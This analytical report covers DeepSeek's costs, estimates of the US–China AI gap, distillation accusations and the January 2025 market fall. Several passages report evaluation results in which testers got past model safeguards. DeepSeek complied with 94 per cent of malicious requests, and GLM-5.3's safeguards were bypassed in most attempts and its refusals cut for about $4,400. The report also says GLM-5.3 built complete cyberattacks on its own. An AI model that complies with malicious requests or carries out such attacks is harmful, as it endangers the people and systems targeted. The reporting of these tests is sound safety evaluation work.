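DeepSeek gave a separate cost for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Most of that went on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful answers. The V3 and R1 figures add up to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the cost of the research that led to the models.

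Outside estimates are much higher because they count the price of buying the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, an assumed round number, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date. That figure is an outsider's guess and covers all of DeepSeek's chips, including those it uses for experiments, other models and customers.

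These figures can all be right. A fair comparison is between the costs of single runs. At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1's final run would have cost about $62 million, roughly eleven times as much as V3's. That is a real achievement for V3, but the cost of its final run is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to build such a model from nothing. Many investors read the figure that way that January.

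### How many months behind

Officials like to express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. To estimate it, an analyst picks a Chinese model, finds the first American model that performed about as well, and counts the months between them. The result depends on which American model the analyst treats as equal and which dates the analyst uses.

Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in testimony to a House Science subcommittee on 8 April 2025. The gap between their training dates was about eight months. Other reasonable comparisons give very different numbers.

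| Models | Dates compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | About 8 months |
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Release: 20 June and 26 December 2024 | 6 months |
| V3 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Release: 22 October and 26 December 2024 | 2 months |
| R1 and o1-preview | Release: 12 September 2024 and 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
| R1 and the full o1 | Release: 5 December 2024 and 20 January 2025 | 6 to 7 weeks |

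Training dates are a better guide than release dates to what each company could do at a given time, because a developer may test a finished model for months before releasing it. But companies seldom publish training dates, so most people use release dates. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing their models, release dates make the American lead look smaller than it is.

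David Sacks mixed two of these choices when he put the American lead at three to six months. He compared R1 with o1 but counted from September, when OpenAI had released only a weaker preview. Counting from the full o1's release would have given less than two months.

### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its first big study of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a news release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives the main results. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way.

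The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. One American model also did similar work for 35 per cent less on average. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

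Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the release that the report made clear "that American AI dominates". The tests don't support such a broad claim, because they covered models from only one Chinese company. Weeks later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones.

CAISI's later reports turn scores into a gap in months with a method borrowed from school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is

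p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a one in two chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

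V4's 800 points put it close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On three public mathematics contests V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, almost as well as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. On a set of mostly unpublished abstract puzzles the scores were 46 and 79.

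CAISI has the stronger case. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But the eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decisions, such as giving mathematics and cyber tasks equal weight and limiting how much text a model may process on each task. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. V4 reversed the 2025 result on price, costing less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

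CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released the model on 16 June. CAISI judged it about equal to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber tasks, a gap of six months overall and four in cyber. Z.ai had claimed that the model roughly matched newer versions of Opus in coding. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a particular set of instructions that Z.ai supplied, which shows how small choices in testing can affect a score.

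A few weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. In one test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In another test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers ran only a few benchmarks.

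Moonshot's own figures looked much better. The blogger scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. An official who saw only Moonshot's list would rate K3 much higher than one who saw only the cyber tests.

### The gap in late 2026

Newer general measures show a shorter gap than the eight months CAISI found for V4. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi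 K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached an American closed model's level within 93 days but trailed the top closed models on the same index by 11 or 12 points.

The gap is harder to measure on cyber tasks. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long attacks against whole networks. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from early and mid-2025. Epoch's Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

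| Source | Model | Kind of ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

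The figures come from different tests, so the table doesn't prove that the gap has narrowed steadily. Epoch and the British institute also compare open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. No public measure includes models that Chinese and American companies haven't released.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee write in the foreword to their joint November 2026 report that nobody can safely assume any longer that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Part of their evidence is a test of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Anthropic's own Claude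 Mythos Preview had done five months before.

A five-month gap is close to the one the chairmen say has disappeared, but a model that far behind can now do more harm. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's testers bypassed in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts using simple techniques. For an official worried about attacks on hospitals, GLM-5.3's open availability and weak safeguards matter more than whether the gap is five months or seven.

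### The distillation accusations

In an advisory published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how six companies build their models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Stan, the agencies say DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024. They say that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT starting in mid-2025, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also say the companies used fraudulent accounts to disguise the traffic.

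Researchers at the security firm Graphistry had already suggested in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

A year before the advisory, in material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but said that the web pages it had collected for V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method didn't need copied answers.

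The dates also limit how much of V3's training data could have been copied. DeepSeek released the model on 26 December 2024, and the main stage of training alone took 54 days. A campaign that began in late 2024 could have supplied data for the end of that stage or for the short final stage, but hardly most of the 14.8 trillion tokens. Copying could still have helped the company, because a small number of good examples at the end of training can greatly change how a model answers.

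The joint report takes up the accusation in the third of its five findings, which says that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The accompanying announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the two committees, both chaired by Republicans, had been investigating since April how American companies came to use Chinese models. The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies.

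Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
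- Chinese developers distilled American models, probably with their government's knowledge. American firms also sell them training data, reportedly worth about $500 million a year.
- Beijing uses open releases, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.
- The risks are growing. For about $4,400, testers cut the share of requests that Z.ai's newest model refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

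The report adds less evidence on distillation than it may seem to, because it relies on the September advisory. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but those developers are the alleged victims and compete with the companies they accuse. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three American companies in the case studies immediately responded to a request for comment.

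It can be hard to tell where a model came from. According to the committees, Anysphere built Composer 2, its leading coding model, on one of Moonshot's models, and the public found out only after an independent developer recognised it. If users of a well-known American product can miss its origin, an intelligence analyst can't expect to tell from a Chinese company's model which American models' answers were used to train it.

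### What a partly copied model reveals

A distilled model can do well on tests its maker might not have known how to train it for, so a high score is weaker evidence of what the company could achieve by itself.

A model's answers don't reveal its design or how its maker trained it, so DeepSeek could not have learned from ChatGPT's replies how to divide V3 into experts or how to train a very large model with 8-bit arithmetic. Outsiders can inspect V3's design in its published weights. Even if the advisory is right, then, the estimate of V3's computing stands, and so does the conclusion that DeepSeek has very good engineers. The cost figure would be less reliable, because American companies may have paid part of the cost of V3's abilities when they trained the models it learned from.

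The gap in months becomes ambiguous too. If a Chinese model matches an American one after four months, its maker may have been four months behind in its own research, or it may have needed four months to collect the American model's answers and train on them. If it copied, American releases are a good guide to what China will have next, and better protection of American models should widen the gap. If it didn't, neither is true, and the company could one day pull ahead without warning.

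One way to tell is to look for abilities the developer could not have copied. GLM-5.3 is close to such a case, because Anthropic says it has cyber skills like those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the general public. But GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and with its outer safeguards switched off, it beat Mythos Preview on one of the two sets of hacking tasks in CAISI's July tests. The advisory lists GPT-5.5 among the models from which Z.ai took billions of tokens.

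## DeepSeek from 2023 to the market fall of 27 January 2025

Anyone who read Chinese could have noticed DeepSeek before it had a product. Its parent, High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that trades on the predictions of computer models, had been buying chips for years. In May 2023 its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a rare interview to the Chinese business publication Waves. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund owned 100 graphics chips in 2015, about 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 by 2021. The last batch were NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100, and went into a cluster called Firefly II, which cost a billion yuan, or roughly $155 million. Washington didn't restrict sales of the A100 to China until late August 2022.

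High-Flyer was open about this. The references in *High Flyer*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, include a Chinese news story from January 2021 with a headline about whether Firefly II was a match for 760,000 computers.

Yu also repeated an estimate that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips, which many people considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch. An analyst who started by looking at who held the chips in May 2023 would therefore have had a very short list, made up of four obvious names and a hedge fund. That list would have been a better lead than the Hangzhou computing vouchers that The Cipher Brief's article recommends following.

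High-Flyer had announced in April that it would build large models, and it named the new company DeepSeek in May. Liang said he aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and would publish most of the results. Venture investors had hesitated because they wanted a quicker return. A reader could conclude that DeepSeek had chips, money and patience, but not how capable it was.

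### The coding model and the price war

DeepSeek released its first model, DeepSeek Coder, in November 2023. It was an open-weight model for writing software, and it soon became popular with programmers. In a later opinion piece for Institutional Investor, the consultant Angelo Calvello described finding scores of Reddit posts from around the end of that year by people who knew and liked DeepSeek's work. Many companies could build a decent coding model, so this one showed that DeepSeek was competent but was not reason enough alone to single it out.

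DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024. The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024) gave it a section of *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, a long SemiAnalysis article on OpenAI's rivals. They wrote that V2 was better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run, and that DeepSeek "did not copy what Western firms did". They called its paper probably the best of the year for its detail, and concluded that "Chinese companies are now competitive as well".

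They also had the numbers to support this. V2 uses 21 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, which is about 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. Patel and Nishball estimated that this was a fifth of the computing used to train Llama 3 70B and a twentieth of that used to train GPT-4. Training V3 later took a little over three times as much computing as V2. A reader who had done this calculation in May would have been impressed by V3's low training cost in December, but not very surprised.

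V2's price was harder to interpret, because a company can always sell at a loss. DeepSeek charged about one yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Patel and Nishball tested whether that could be profitable. DeepSeek said a server with eight H800s could produce more than 50,000 tokens a second, or 180 million an hour, which would bring in about $50 at its prices. Such a server cost about $15 an hour in China, so the gross margin could reach 70 per cent if the server were always busy. Real servers aren't, but there was plenty of room. (By January 2025 SemiAnalysis had changed its mind and thought DeepSeek was serving its models at cost to win customers.)

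DeepSeek's Chinese competitors supplied better evidence. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product within five days. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then cut its best model to DeepSeek's price, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. These companies had reason to dismiss a small rival's claims, but they gave up revenue to match its price. An analyst who couldn't follow the V2 paper could have inferred from the price war that competitors who understood it took it seriously.

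Some of the Western press also noticed DeepSeek. The Financial Times profiled the company on 9 June 2024 under the headline "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer". Around the same time, Catherine Thorbecke wrote at Bloomberg that a new DeepSeek coding model had "impressed much of the global tech community". She added that its makers claimed to beat competitors at a fraction of the cost despite US limits on chips, almost the same story that led investors to sell seven months later.

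### What Liang said in July 2024

Liang spoke to Waves again in July. Most English-speaking readers had to wait at least four months for *Deepseek*, an annotated translation in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its full title describes the company as "the quiet giant leading China's AI race". The translation was out by the end of the year, when the ArnoldIT blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it.

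Three of Liang's answers would have been useful to an analyst. He said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its real constraint was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this disadvantage to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek was working to close both gaps. He also said it would keep releasing its models openly.

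A reader of the interview could have predicted that DeepSeek would keep finding ways to train with less computing, because it had to, and that it would publish them. The interview was also a recruiting pitch, so Liang had reason to exaggerate his team's originality, but he had little to gain from admitting a fourfold handicap.

### R1-Lite and V3

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite, on its chat website. It had not yet released the weights or a paper, so outsiders could only ask the model questions. ChinaTalk, introducing its translation, reported that the model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The comparison slightly overstated DeepSeek's result, because OpenAI had so far released only the weaker o1-preview. Even so, a Chinese company had produced something close to OpenAI's newest kind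 of model about ten weeks after o1-preview came out.

Two months before the market fell, ChinaTalk also reported a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. If he was even roughly right, DeepSeek had substantial resources.

V3 followed on 26 December, with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576 million and listed what that figure excluded. DeepSeek also disclosed in the report that it had trained V3 partly on examples from an R1-type reasoning model. By New Year, a careful reader knew that DeepSeek had a cheap and very strong general model and a working method for teaching models to reason. The obvious next step was to apply the method to V3, which is how DeepSeek made R1. This is easier to see in hindsight, but predicting it required no secret information or unusual imagination,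 and even the release date would have been fairly easy to guess to within a few months.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. To make it, the company used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, the program gave each answer a score, and the software compared that score with the rest of the group:

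advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the only right one scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the right one more likely. After many rounds, the model had learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work, because answers that did so were more often right. It could learn this without human-written reasoning to imitate, although DeepSeek did train the final version, R1, on some worked examples to make its reasoning easier to read.

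DeepSeek trained R1 using a technique called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It had described GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, so this part of R1's training method had been public for almost a year when the model was released.

A reasoning model mattered at the time because many people in the industry had begun to doubt that training bigger models on more text would be enough to keep improving them. OpenAI's o1 had offered another way to make progress. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says many people saw reasoning as the most promising direction for AI research. It was the area where America was most likely to have a new lead, and DeepSeek had nearly caught up within months.

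*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) offered a less alarming explanation for DeepSeek's speed. It argued that reasoning was a new field with easy gains, which a company with a good base model could make with fairly little computing. It expected catching up to take longer once everyone had made the easy improvements. It also pointed out that a month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper to use and beat R1 on the few tests Google reported, but received "none of the hype".

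R1 was much cheaper to use than o1, though. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a study by Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026).

### A quiet week, then a record fall

For several days after R1's release, investors went on buying AI shares.

- **15 January:** DeepSeek launched its phone app, according to Liu (2025), in *What is the DeepSeek effect*.
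- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1. It was the day of President Trump's inauguration and a public holiday, so US markets were closed.
- **22 January:** AI shares rose sharply after Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres.
- **24 January:** Meta said it would raise its capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares reached a record high.
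- **25 and 26 January:** Over the weekend "buzz grew" about the model's low cost, as Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) put it. On the Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".
- **27 January:** By Monday DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's US store, and share prices fell.

NVIDIA's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January, closing at $118.42, down from $142.62 the previous Friday. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* put the loss in market value at $589 billion. Reuters reported $593 billion in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025), probably because its data supplier counted slightly more NVIDIA shares. Both figures are more than double the previous record for a single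 company's one-day loss, which NVIDIA had also set, in September 2024.

The losses were very uneven. The table combines figures from Carew and colleagues, Taboga and Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
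| NVIDIA | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing, Stargate partner | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Search, cloud computing, AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing, OpenAI investor | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media, AI models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

### What the explanations can and can't account for

The pattern of losses is consistent with investors doubting future demand for chips. Shares in companies that supply data centres fell furthest, while shares in Meta, which had just promised to spend heavily on data centres, rose. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an American wealth manager, told Carew and colleagues that the worry was lower demand for chips, new power stations and large data centres. If investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take American AI companies' customers, Microsoft and Alphabet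 should have done worse. That test is imperfect, because both companies have large businesses besides AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded.

An event study, which compares share returns around a piece of news with the returns otherwise expected, supports the same interpretation from the buyers' side. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that the US companies most exposed to generative AI gained 1.2 per cent relative to the least exposed ones around DeepSeek's release. The effect was stronger at companies that were short of money or had confidential information to protect, which have the most to gain from a cheap model they can run themselves. Investors apparently saw DeepSeek as bad news for companies that sold computing and mildly good news for those that bought AI.

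But doubt about chip demand can't explain the date. The grounds for it had been public since 26 December.

Misreading the cost figure made the doubt worse. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) dated R1 to December and gave V3's cost as R1's, though he added that the figure excluded earlier research. Reuters dated V3 to 10 January, a fortnight too late. On the day of the fall, Fortune (2025) reported that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, which is true only of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside it. R1 itself is as big as V3 and needs a powerful server, so an investor who believed the laptop claim had a plausible but mistaken reason to sell NVIDIA shares. A fund manager quoted by Reuters made much the same mistake but drew the opposite conclusion, that DeepSeek was for phones and PCs and so did not threaten makers of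 data-centre chips.

Comparisons with American models were also often lopsided. Taboga cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that training Llama 3.1 cost $170 million, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure. That estimate works out at about $5.50 per chip-hour, whereas DeepSeek assumed $2. At equal prices, the ratio is 11. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still repeats the mistake about which model DeepSeek's figure covers, giving under $6 million as the cost of training R1.

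Still, people could have misread the figure at any time in the previous month. Patel and colleagues compared this misreading to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. The V3 report had included a warning about the figure from the start.

High share prices help explain the size of the fall. NVIDIA's share price more than tripled in 2023 and rose another 171 per cent in 2024, to about nine times its level two years before. The company was valued at 56 times its yearly earnings, so its shares could fall a long way if its results disappointed investors. MNI's *Could The Tech Sell-off Have More Legs?* noted that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was more concentrated in a few shares than at any time since the dot-com crash of 2000. When many investors hold the same shares for the same reason, they tend to sell together.

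This explanation is plausible but poorly documented. Concentration in an index doesn't show who owned the shares or how much they had borrowed to buy them. The best evidence may be that NVIDIA had lost $279 billion in market value in one day the previous September, in a fall that China did not cause.

The remaining explanation, the app, is the only one of the four whose timing fits. It had been available for less than two weeks and reached the top of Apple's chart just as the market fell. Anyone with a phone could now try a free Chinese chatbot that seemed as good as ChatGPT. App rankings are evidence of popularity, but they have no bearing on how many chips DeepSeek had used or how many anyone would need in future. The app's main effect was probably to make many people look at claims that specialists had been discussing for weeks.

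None of the event studies can separate these causes. Taboga measures the change from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January, one trading day in the middle of earnings season, and warns that his figures don't show cause and effect. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 model releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds tended to fall by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and to rise by about as much around open ones, so investors may see the two kinds differently. His results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

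### The recovery and the case for more chips

NVIDIA's shares rose by about 9 per cent the next day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. They regained only about $10.70 of the $24.20 lost and were still almost a tenth below Friday's close. In March 2025, *Markets caught in cross-currents*, a review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counted the episode among "a few jitters" that had not spoiled investors' generally good mood. A year after the fall, the shares stood at about $188, according to the market-news site AllMind, roughly a third higher than before it.

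Many of those who thought investors had overreacted cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Applied to AI, the argument depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If the computing needed for each answer falls by 90 per cent, total computing halves if people ask for five times as many answers and doubles if they ask for twenty times as many. Sheehan described both possibilities the day after the fall and called the long-term effect "deeply uncertain". Reasoning models also use far more computing on each answer than ordinary chatbots, which increases demand for computing even if the number of questions stays the same.

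Events since then have favoured the optimists. Taboga reports that weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. NVIDIA's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Prices did fall, as the pessimists had expected. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had cut the price of its flagship model by 80 per cent.

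Investors who sold on 27 January because they expected the world to need fewer chips were wrong, at least for the following year and a half. It is less clear that the Jevons paradox explains why demand grew. Models also became much more capable over that period, and companies began using them as agents that work for hours on a single task. Demand for chips might have soared even if the price of using AI had not fallen. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was closer to the truth than the panic, but they still called the paradox "overhyped".

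### Why it took a week

Holidays account for some of the delay. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview recorded soon after the market fall, Kevin Xu, a technology investor and former White House press aide, points out that the company chose two of the worst days for publicity, the day after Christmas and the day of a presidential inauguration. He adds that people like him took about a week to grasp what R1 meant.

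Inattention may not be to blame for the rest. Outside developers tested R1 during that week and found that it was good, and an investor may reasonably wait for independent confirmation before believing a company's own test scores. The downloads were also new information, since nobody had known whether Americans would use a Chinese chatbot.

But neither development was relevant to the shares investors were selling. Testing R1 could not confirm what V3 had cost to train, and DeepSeek published no new cost figure that week. The claim that frightened people on 27 January was the one in the December report, with the same exclusions. Investors had four full trading days after R1's release to act on it, and for part of that time they were bidding AI shares up. The difference on the Monday was that far more people were talking about DeepSeek. As Patel and colleagues wrote that Friday, "The company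 is not new, but the obsessive hype is." *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) treats the two dates as separate events, listing R1's release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on the 27th.

Investors took a week to notice R1, but by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, they were watching for the next Chinese release. Taboga found that prices moved almost immediately, and the S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent, as it had in January 2025. NVIDIA lost 4.6 per cent, and the heaviest losses fell on Moonshot's Chinese competitors, with Zhipu down 35 per cent. K3 was priced like a leading American model, and Moonshot did not claim that training it had been unusually cheap. A wider slump in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran make the two market falls harder to compare.

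## Why Washington was surprised

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an interview on The Ezra Klein Show podcast, that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its coding model. Five weeks before the interview came out, President Trump's press secretary had told reporters that the National Security Council was "looking into" DeepSeek. Both statements can be true because they came from different administrations and concern different people, and the same is true of much of the other conflicting testimony about DeepSeek.

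### Who knew and who didn't

Buchanan's colleagues seem to have known a good deal about DeepSeek. He says they read its papers, saw its engineers improve throughout 2024, and were encouraged when Liang said his biggest obstacle was getting advanced chips. He thinks V3, released in December 2024, was the one that should have attracted attention.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, its staff also told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and the intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). She called DeepSeek's arrival "jarring" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

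Some Pentagon staff had DeepSeek's software on their own machines. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that military personnel began downloading an earlier release of its code in the autumn of 2024. Security teams raised no concern because they hadn't realised that the code was Chinese. In late January, staff connected work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the Pentagon's network agency began blocking the site on the 28th. (The opinion article in The Cipher Brief says employees opened the chatbot in the autumn, which seems to run the two events together.)

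The evidence that DeepSeek surprised the CIA is weaker. Zegart says it did in the Hoover Institution conversation, but she doesn't say how she knows. Chip Usher, who leads the intelligence work at the think tank SCSP, reached a similar view in The Cipher Brief's *Inside China's DeepSeek AI Miracle*. He called it a guess, said he had no access to current intelligence reports, and inferred it from how startled investors and policymakers were.

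In Congress that week, Senator Mark Warner asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" and Senator John Cornyn said somebody had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying (Bloomberg Government, *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025). Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had been its chairman until that month, so he could see more secret intelligence than almost anyone else in Congress. His question was still sensible, since most of the claims about R1 came from its maker. He also couldn't have told reporters about a secret assessment if he had read one.

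Most of these witnesses had a stake in the account they gave. Buchanan was defending his record, OpenAI benefits when the government worries about China, and Usher's organisation campaigns for more spending on technology intelligence. Warner and the press secretary are better witnesses to what officials understood at the time, because they spoke during the week of the market fall rather than months later.

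### Did the agencies collect too little?

A lack of intelligence collection does not explain the surprise well. By the start of 2025, an analyst could have forecast R1 from public material alone. The White House was reading DeepSeek's research papers, and the Pentagon had the company's code on its workstations.

Washington could have expected R1 without secret collection, but such collection might have revealed the release date, how many chips DeepSeek really had, and whether the company had trained on the outputs of American models. People in Washington argued about the last two after the market fell, and better collection would have helped settle that argument.

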